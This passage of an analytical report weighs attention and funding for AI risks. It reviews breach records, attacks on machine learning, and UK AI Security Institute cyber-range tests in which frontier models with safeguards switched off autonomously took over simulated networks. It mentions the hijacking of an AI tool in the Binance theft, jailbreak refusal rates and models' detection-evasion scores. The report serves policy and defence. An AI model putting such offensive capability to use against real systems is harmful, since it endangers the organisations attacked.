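*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the best count of which AI risks American officials write about. It covers 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, proposed bills and executive orders, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, had classified each document by the risks it mentioned and whether it set out clear measures against them.

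| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
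| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fewer than 6% of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, the danger closest to the warnings of 2023, while four times as many mention fraud. Federal documents neglect some present harms, such as damage to the environment and to job quality, but discussion of AI takeover can hardly have displaced them, since it is just as rare. Hung and colleagues suggest that these harms receive little attention because they raise disputes about values and fairness that are hard to settle.

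The comparison is less reassuring if the supposed distraction includes misuse, because more documents mention dangerous capabilities, or cyberattacks and weapons, than mention discrimination. But one document can mention several risks, so this doesn't show that one risk displaced another. Hung and colleagues also count a bill that never passed the same as a law, and leave out general laws that apply to AI. Their totals don't show how legislators spent their time, or whether attention to fraud and bias fell after 2023.

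### Whether worries about AI help one another

Many people who work on catastrophic risk say that concern about one AI threat usually makes action on the others more likely. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article by Brauner and Chan, made an early version of this case, arguing that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. A law that makes companies test their models before release, or pay for the damage those models cause, can apply both to a biased hiring tool and to a model that helps people build weapons.

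Price adds that early decisions about a technology can limit people's later options. Governments that let companies keep their models secret while the harms are small may find it harder to demand access when the harms are large.

One of the distraction argument's best-known supporters has abandoned it. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan, who later compared AI to electricity in an essay with Sayash Kapoor, was quoted by Techdirt as saying that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" long-term concerns to divert attention from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. By then he also doubted the version about political campaigns. He said that since Biden's executive order, people worried about safety and people worried about ethics had often benefited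 from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

*Nature*'s charge that the warnings serve technology companies has a similar weakness. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it assumes talk of extinction caused the hype and investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. They accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. But companies also worry about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands.

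The best objection to the complements view is that institutions can attend to only so much. Blake Richards and three co-authors make it in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, arguing that because people also take cues from one another about what matters, a subject that everyone is discussing can crowd out others. They were thinking partly of problems outside AI, such as climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, which a survey about AI's harms would miss. They concede that talk of rogue superintelligence may draw policymakers to AI safety, but worry that using such an emotive subject could backfire.

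Both sides can be right about the same legislature. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, eight of them about present harms. If alarm about extinction leads it to hold 15, with ten about present harms, their share falls from 80% to 67% but their number rises from eight to ten. If the committee has time for only ten hearings and gives four to extinction, present harms lose two. The total may well grow in the first year of an alarm, because politicians are new to the subject. Once the calendar is full, new hearings have to replace others, which may be about healthcare or housing instead of other AI harms.

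The British summit shows why such a case is hard to judge. One in four of its roundtables dealt with present harms, but without the fear of catastrophe the summit might not have been held.

Some people complain instead that present issues take attention from future threats. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that AI development should be shut down, has said that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Evidence that fear of extinction doesn't reduce concern about bias doesn't show whether concern about bias reduces fear of extinction. Experts don't all focus on one kind of threat. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks that most concerned them for 2025–2030, and no risk was chosen by more than 27% of them. The five most popular choices included disinformation and the loss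 of a shared sense of reality as well as weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

### Comparing the budgets

Money is easier to count than attention. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, estimates how much each main donor gives to AI safety. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough, and some grants appear twice because one donor gives through another. They cover only grants, not what AI companies spend on making their own models safe.

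The market research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that the world would spend $213 billion on information security that year and $240 billion in 2026. On those figures, the AI safety grants equal about 0.3% of security spending in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026.

The ratio limits how much harm diversion could do, and it means AI safety grants can't be the reason that hospitals and companies leave their software unpatched. If every dollar of the 2026 grants had come out of cybersecurity, returning it all would increase security budgets by less than 1%. The gain in safety would probably be smaller still, because each additional dollar adds less protection than the one before. Even if the real total for AI safety were ten times larger, it would be only 7.5% of security spending.

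Public health preparedness has much less money, so moving a large part of the AI safety money there would make a real difference. The main federal programme that helps American states and cities prepare for health emergencies received about $735 million in the 2024 fiscal year. The AI safety grants expected for 2026 are more than twice that, and they also exceed what Congress granted in the bioterrorism act of 2002, before adjusting for inflation. But Congress funds the health programme and private donors fund most AI safety grants, so cutting one wouldn't automatically increase the other.

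Diversion is most plausible where a single donor funds work on both future and present threats. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety and supports about a dozen causes in all. In 2025 it gave at least $400 million of its roughly $1 billion in donations to AI safety, and the digest's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion for AI safety alone. That would leave nothing for its other causes if its total giving stayed the same, but they would not have to lose anything if the total grew by $600 million. It may grow that much, since the organisation is looking for more donors.

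So far, the money does not seem to come from donors won over by the recent alarm. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors have supported the field for a long time. Some of the money also pays for the basics. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, for which the bulletin gives a tentative figure of $250 million in 2026, includes biosecurity and cybersecurity.

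Organisations that work on AI's present harms are a different case because their budgets are very small. In August 2023, a few months after the alarm about future AI threats began, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its previous grant in 2021. Ford also gave DAIR, the institute that published the Stochastic Parrots statement, $550,000 a year, up from about $330,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

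These grants are evidence against an immediate collapse in funding, though foundations can take months to approve a grant, and donations might otherwise have grown faster. Even a small share of AI safety money would be a large sum for groups this small. Moving 1% of the 2026 AI safety grants to them would provide $18 million, enough to cover the Ford Foundation's yearly grant to the Algorithmic Justice League 40 times over.

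The totals may also change quickly. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put spending on reducing the risk from AI at $10–50 million a year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support broad spending of $37–100 billion a year. Most of that would go to other causes, but a tenth of the lower figure would give AI safety $3.7 billion, about twice the total expected for 2026.

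### Scarce specialists

A field can be small in money and still take people whom another field can't replace, as the smallpox campaign did with nurses.

Comparing budgets can miss how much work on future AI threats takes from work on present ones, because it doesn't show where the researchers come from. Suppose that 500 people in the world know how to test AI systems for bias and similar faults. A new fund of $100 million a year for catastrophic risk pays for 200 researchers at $500,000 each, including computing, and hires half of them from that group. The fund is less than 0.05% of world security spending, but it has taken a fifth of the 500 away from testing for present faults.

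If the fund pays newcomers to learn the work, the group may recover from the shortage within a few years and end up larger than before. Several AI safety donors pay for courses, mentoring and career changes. If the fund only offers higher salaries to existing experts, the older work loses them for as long as the salaries last.

The effect also depends on what the specialists do in their new jobs. Someone who tests models for bias may use much the same methods to test them for dangerous capabilities, and may publish tools that both kinds of researcher can use. A security engineer who leaves a hospital to protect an AI company's models still works on patches and access controls, but the hospital loses his work.

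## What records of real cyberattacks show

If ordinary security already stops AI-assisted attacks, a hospital loses little by keeping its engineers working on patches and access controls. Cybersecurity is the best field for checking this because investigators have recorded how intruders got in during thousands of real break-ins.

### Familiar weaknesses, faster attackers

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security teams originally used these programs to test their own networks. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The best-known framework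 is Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC added that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools inside the frameworks gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. It thought that best practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is the coverage form of the argument, from an agency that handles the incidents. By then, eleven weeks had passed since Bilnoski forecast at Billington that the old defences would stop the attacks of the next 18 months, and the forecast had been accurate so far.

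The attackers' methods had changed. Compared with people working without them, the frameworks are faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. An attacker can now find a forgotten key in minutes that might have gone unnoticed for years.

The learning matters because, in Lohn's model, attackers who learn can defeat even many layers of defence unless the defender detects them along the way. Defenders can currently do this because the frameworks are easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that this may change if the frameworks' makers start to prioritise stealth. A stealthier framework could do much more damage through the same weaknesses.

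### How breaches begin

The 2026 edition of the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), a yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon, found that 31% of data breaches began with a software flaw (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). That was up from 20% the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). Software flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years.

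In its announcement, Verizon linked this to AI, which it said was speeding up attacks "from months to hours". But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers thought the main cause was that organisations were falling further behind with patching, though they expected new AI models to worsen the problem. This is good evidence for fixing the basics, since slow patching seems to have helped attackers more than AI has.

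Stolen passwords were the first recorded step in 13% of breaches but played some part in 39%, according to Passwork, a company that sells password software. Stronger logins could therefore interrupt many attacks that began in some other way.

Verizon also found that outside suppliers and partners were involved in 48% of breaches, which limits how much an organization can protect itself by fixing its own basics. A hospital can patch every machine it owns and still have its patients' records stolen through a billing company, another example of the weakest-link problem.

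British records are similar. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant. In large organisations, 88% of incidents started with attacks on software exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of genuine accounts, or attacks on remote-access services. Constantin (2026) gives these figures in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*.

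Investigators have seldom found evidence that attackers used AI. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked between July and September 2026. Rapid7 concluded that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology was improving. The 8% is probably too low, because investigators usually can't tell whether a criminal used a chatbot to write a phishing email or code. Even so, human attackers were clearly still behind most of the incidents.

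### A claim that practitioners corrected

Some warnings about AI attacks have been badly exaggerated. In 2025, a working paper from MIT Sloan's cybersecurity group and the company Safe Security attributed about 80% of the ransomware attacks it examined to criminals using AI. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who follows ransomware gangs, said publicly that the claim had no basis. Other practitioners agreed, and MIT withdrew the paper.

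Rapid7's 8% comes from at least a year later and covers all kinds of incident, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But it is hard to see how AI could have been behind four-fifths of ransomware attacks in earlier years and then so few incidents in 2026. A hospital that believed the paper might have bought AI-detection tools before it had working backups. People who knew ordinary attacks well spotted the error, which is a good reason to ask them before paying for targeted preparation.

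### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, during which they held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the company's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

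If Segal is right, ordinary precautions could have interrupted the attack at several points. Least privilege, for example, applies to an AI tool as much as to a member of staff. But the number of new steps in an attack doesn't show how much they mattered. Suppose a theft took ten steps and only one was new. Blocking any of the nine old steps would have stopped it, unless the thieves had another way to do the same thing, but the new step may also have made the theft possible. A company that applied least privilege to its staff but forgot its AI tools would have a gap that no earlier breach had exposed.

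### Attacks on machine learning

An older version of the dispute concerned attacks on AI systems themselves. A machine-learning spam filter, for example, scores each email. Someone who knows the filter's internal workings can use a mathematical quantity called the gradient to calculate which small changes to an email would alter its score the most. Researchers have published many attacks of this kind and many defences against them.

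Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use much simpler tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose AI system looks for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

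Attackers had little reason to use more sophisticated methods. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector in as few tries as possible, the winners and the third-place team relied only on what they already knew about phishing. Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time.

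The slides for "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" are more cautious than the paper's title. They return at the end to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)." If an attacker used gradients to fool a detector and nobody noticed, the incident would never appear in a database.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked when a company should pay for a "robust" model, one that is hard to fool. Robust models tend to make more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the robust model is worth having only if

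z < A × p.

If a normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. It may also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train. Raff and colleagues therefore advised most companies against using one.

The answer depends heavily on how much damage a successful attack does. If it does 20 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation favours the robust model even if its accuracy falls to 79%. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in damage can be very large, and they single out banks, governments and companies that supply models to others as organisations that should worry.

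A review of eight cases that people had described as real attacks on machine learning found that most were demonstrations by researchers or had an easier remedy than a robust model. In the largest fraud among them, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a Chinese government tax office's face-recognition system and took $77 million. Registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have made the fraud much harder. The clearest exception was an antivirus product that trusted certain features, which attackers could copy into malicious files. Anyone could buy the product and study it, so a more robust model was one of the few remedies.

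The sceptics were right about gradient-based attacks, and later evidence still supports them. Raff and colleagues kept their main conclusion in their 2025 revision. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) still consider it highly unrealistic that outsiders would have the necessary access to the systems that watch networks for intruders.

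Attackers now use AI to carry out ordinary break-ins, and companies have given AI tools enough access to make them worth hijacking. The 2022 evidence wasn't relevant to either development because it concerned one kind of attack, which attackers could replace with easier methods. Raff and colleagues had also warned that if a company improved only its ordinary security, attacks on its models would eventually become the easiest way in.

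### What the records leave out

Records of attacks show what attackers were doing some time ago. Verizon's 2026 study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so its data were about seven to 18 months old when it came out. Verizon noted that the data predate the latest advances in frontier models. The NCSC's annual figures stop in August 2026, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

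Such evidence can go out of date within weeks, as it did that autumn. In June, the Five Eyes agencies had warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by 22 September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. A sceptic could fairly have cited this as evidence that the warning was overblown. Nine weeks later, the NCSC announced that attacks had been rising since September. In December, it issued its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

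The records also leave out undetected attacks, which are unlikely to be a random sample of all attacks. Suppose that 80 of every 100 AI-assisted break-ins are noisy and use known weaknesses, while 20 are quiet and use unknown ones. If investigators detect 95% of the noisy break-ins and 10% of the quiet ones, they will record 76 noisy break-ins and two quiet ones. Known weaknesses will then account for 97% of recorded break-ins, although the true figure is 80%. These numbers are invented, but the NCSC's finding covers only what it has seen, and its remark that today's frameworks are noisy is a reason to take the possibility of such a bias seriously.

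Broad categories can also hide new methods. Attacks on software exposed to the internet are one of the four common ways into large British organisations. This category covers both an attack through a flaw that the software's maker fixed three years earlier and one through a zero-day that an AI model discovered that morning. Patching would have stopped only the first. The 88% therefore shows where to put layers of defence, but not how many of the attacks patching would have stopped.

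The records also cannot show what more capable attackers would do to organisations that have already fixed the basics, because past attackers mostly took the easiest route. When AI models broke into real systems during safety tests in the summer of 2026, most of them also used basic methods, such as exposed passwords, but they may not have needed anything better.

### Attack times and repair times

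Attackers now exploit serious flaws an average of three days after the flaws become public, according to Rapid7's figures for July to September 2026. *Rapid7 warns of three-day gap before attacks exploit flaws* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 71% of the exploitation happened within seven days. If both figures describe the same flaws and the average is a mean, the slowest 29% add at least two days to that average, so the other 71% must have been attacked within about a day and a half on average. That is close to the two-day mean in the earlier patching example, where cutting the delay from 30 days to seven achieved very little.

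These figures cover only flaws that somebody attacked. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the quarter, 7% fewer than in the quarter before, so the record number of patches had not yet led to a record number of exploited flaws. A security team could do a great deal of good by fixing about one flaw every two days if it knew in advance which ones attackers would exploit. Usually it finds out when attacks begin, which is too late to protect the first victims.

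Repairs take far longer. The ratings company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Verizon's median was shorter, but it rose from 32 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, and CPO Magazine puts the increase at almost two weeks. The two medians probably differ because they come from different samples. By either measure, a typical organisation is still exposed weeks after the first attacks.

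The US cyber agency CISA keeps a list of security flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws that Verizon detected on their systems, according to *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026). The share had fallen since the previous study, but the list had also grown, so some organisations may have patched as much as before and still fallen behind.

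The security company Detectify examined 1,293 firms and found that between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*. This may sound worse than it is, because flaws that a firm fixes quickly soon drop out of the count. If a firm discovers 100 flaws a month, fixes 90 of them within a week and never fixes the other ten, about 92% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old after five years. The finding therefore shows that firms abandon some flaws, but not how fast they fix the rest.

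### Why faster patching is a different job

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September 2026 why doing the basics faster is different from doing more of the same. Automated tools work well with a clear signal of success, and attackers have one because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

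Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails usually loses only a little time, whereas a bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a badly written firewall rule can stop the company from doing business. Chismon argued that a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. In his view, defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

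Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital tests every patch for ten days because one in 200 would otherwise break something, at a cost of £50,000. Installing a patch at once therefore costs £250 on average. Waiting leaves the flaw open, and the chance that an attacker uses it against the hospital in those ten days is one in 10,000. If a break-in would cost £1 million, waiting costs £100 on average, so the hospital is right to test first. If AI raises the chance to one in 2,000, waiting costs £500, and the hospital should install patches at once. But if it installs 1,000 a year, it can expect about five breakdowns, costing £250,000 in total.

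Patching faster has made the hospital safer from attackers but less reliable day to day. It could avoid most of the loss of reliability if it could test a patch in hours instead of ten days. But somebody first has to build the testing system and train people to use it, which takes time, as it does for any new defence.

A possible example came in November 2026, when a series of outages hit organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

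The NCSC warned that organisations using new AI models to search their systems for flaws could become less secure if they had no process for fixing what they found, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. It still thought patching known flaws and controlling access mattered more for most organisations than zero-days.

The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. One critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK pointed out that the agency blames many successful attacks on outdated systems, late updates and weak access controls, and asked how automatic repair could work in those conditions. An AI agent can't install a patch that nobody has written for an obsolete machine, so some of the basics have to come before the new defence. Chismon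 accepted that making autonomous defence safe was an unsolved problem that would take time and research. Until then, he wanted organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way".

He advised starting with tasks where an error does little harm, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts. For anything riskier, the NCSC suggests considering the action's reach, potential damage, predictability and reversibility, and how critical the system is. By those criteria, automatically blocking one suspicious account is a better first step than automatically changing a hospital's whole network.

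### Whether organisations follow the advice

Security experts told Axios in June 2026 that many companies could protect themselves adequately by putting more effort into the basics (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*). But one of them, Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC, said many medium-sized companies lacked the resources to keep up with AI-assisted attacks.

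Such advice has spread slowly in Britain. Since 2014, the government has backed Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access controls and defences against malicious software. A government survey in 2024 found that only 12% of businesses had heard of it. Organisations earn tens of thousands of certificates a year, and Britain has more than five million businesses, though most are tiny and some follow the same practices without a certificate.

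The scheme gives organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. That is much shorter than the median times that Moody's and Verizon found, but most of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked began within seven days, so a firm could meet the standard and still install a fix a week after attacks began.

Low uptake strengthens the case for the basics in one respect. Suppose best practice would stop 95% of AI-assisted attacks, 30% of organisations follow it, and attackers choose their targets at random. It would then stop 28.5% of all AI-assisted attacks. Improving it to stop every attack on the organisations that follow it would add only 1.5 percentage points, whereas persuading another 30% of organisations to adopt it would add 28.5. But officials have been trying to persuade organisations for more than a decade, and spending money on repeating the advice may achieve much less than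 spending it on automatic updates, safer products or help for firms that can't afford security staff.

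## What tests of frontier models show about well-kept networks and cryptography

To find out how an AI model would fare against a well-kept network, which attack records can't show, testers can build one and have the model attack it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where it can safely try attacks and score them. In 2026, AISI reported results from a badly defended range in April and a much better defended one in December.

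### A badly defended network

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

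AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview, once given access, could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. The test range had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI advised organisations to attend to the basics and recommended the Cyber Essentials scheme. This advice fitted the evidence because the network the model compromised was weakly defended.

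AISI had not tested Claude Mythos on a hardened network and had written that it could not say for sure what would happen on one. Some readers were still more reassured by the result than they should have been. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, for example, reported that the model couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

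*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial controls, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

### A network built to good practice

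AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Its protections include separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated machine for administrators' most sensitive work, and security software that looks for malicious activity on the computers, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

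AISI had left a weak route into The Last Ones for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that the designers and reviewers had missed. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the research systems and gave it no further help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
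|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three models come from OpenAI. A fault in the test equipment ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

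Twelve successes out of twelve are unlikely to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 75%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all twelve attacks were on one network, and a model that always succeeds against Zero Energy might fail against another network with equally good defences.

Both Astra models did original research during the attacks, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the target systems, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. A barrier holds only until somebody makes a new discovery, so it gives little more protection than friction if a model can make that discovery in less than a day.

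A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the general aim. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in November, and AISI said its own results supported the rating.

### How the test differed from a real attack

OpenAI's public models refuse many requests for help with hacking, but AISI tested versions with those safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to trick its models into giving such help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A break-in that takes many hours requires repeated help from the model, so tricking it once may not be enough. A member of the public therefore can't expect to repeat AISI's results with the version OpenAI sells.

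Zero Energy had no active defenders either. Its security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. The models only had to gain control once, and did not have to stay hidden, keep their access or steal anything.

AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively started as intruders with a foothold in the network but no login. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence about what happens after an intruder gets in than about whether one can get in.

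AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored logins, because they worked badly on simulated machines. The systems had only the updates available before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A real company in that state would probably not have met the Cyber Essentials standard. Prompt patching would have stopped the models if they relied on flaws that software makers had fixed in the meantime, but not if they relied on zero-days.

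Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users. Some attacks were impossible because there were no employees to deceive or forgotten machines to find, but a model also had less to search. The lack of internet access may have made the models look weaker than they are, and AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

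### Old advice on a shorter deadline

The NCSC responded the same day, 1 December, in a post by Peter Haigh that KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes at length. The agency warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or a stricter government framework. It added that such attacks would probably be detectable.

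Its recommendations closely resembled those of the Five Eyes agencies in June, and the NCSC acknowledged that none of them was new.

The NCSC set a new deadline for systems that remain exposed to the internet, asking organisations to patch them "within hours (rather than days)". Judging by the median Moody's found, a typical organisation would have to patch more than a hundred times faster, and few could do that without first automating how they test and install updates. The NCSC also told organisations that any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. A company that decided in 2025 to leave a weakness unfixed because few attackers could exploit it should reconsider.

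There may be little time to do so. AISI's work suggests that open models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to gain similar hacking ability during 2027.

The price of an attack won't protect many organisations at that point. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacks on 100 networks like Zero Energy would total about $17,000, which one modest ransom could cover.

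### Whether AI can outrun the basics

On 3 November, four weeks before AISI's announcement, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger came from long-tolerated weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a large scale, not from AI inventing new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His description fits the records of real attacks, but it fits Zero Energy less well, because the models worked out new techniques against a network whose designers had tried to leave no weakness.

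Good practice did make a difference, though. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that AISI tested earlier in the year, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy. Unless it was worse at hacking than its predecessor, Zero Energy's better defences kept out a model that could have finished The Last Ones. By mid-November OpenAI had models that beat both, so the better defences held against the company's best model for about four months. They will hold for longer against criminals who have to wait for open models.

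If "AI can't outrun the basics" means that ordinary preventive measures will keep a frontier model out, Zero Energy is strong evidence against it, despite the setup error and the missing updates. But the lists of basics also include logs, rehearsed responses and backups, which AISI's test did not cover. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had neither, so the most important test has not yet been done.

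Other evidence on active defenders is thin and mixed. The US agency CISA employs red teams, specialists who attack organisations with permission to test their defences. In 2026 its teams took high-level control of networks at two critical infrastructure organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). One organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, while the other's detected nothing. The attackers were human and two organisations are a tiny sample, but a security team can evidently miss an intruder.

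The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more at breaking in than at evading detection. In attacks on real software and hardware, its success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, and GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. These results agree with the NCSC's view that today's AI attacks are noisy, and they make monitoring the most promising of the basics.

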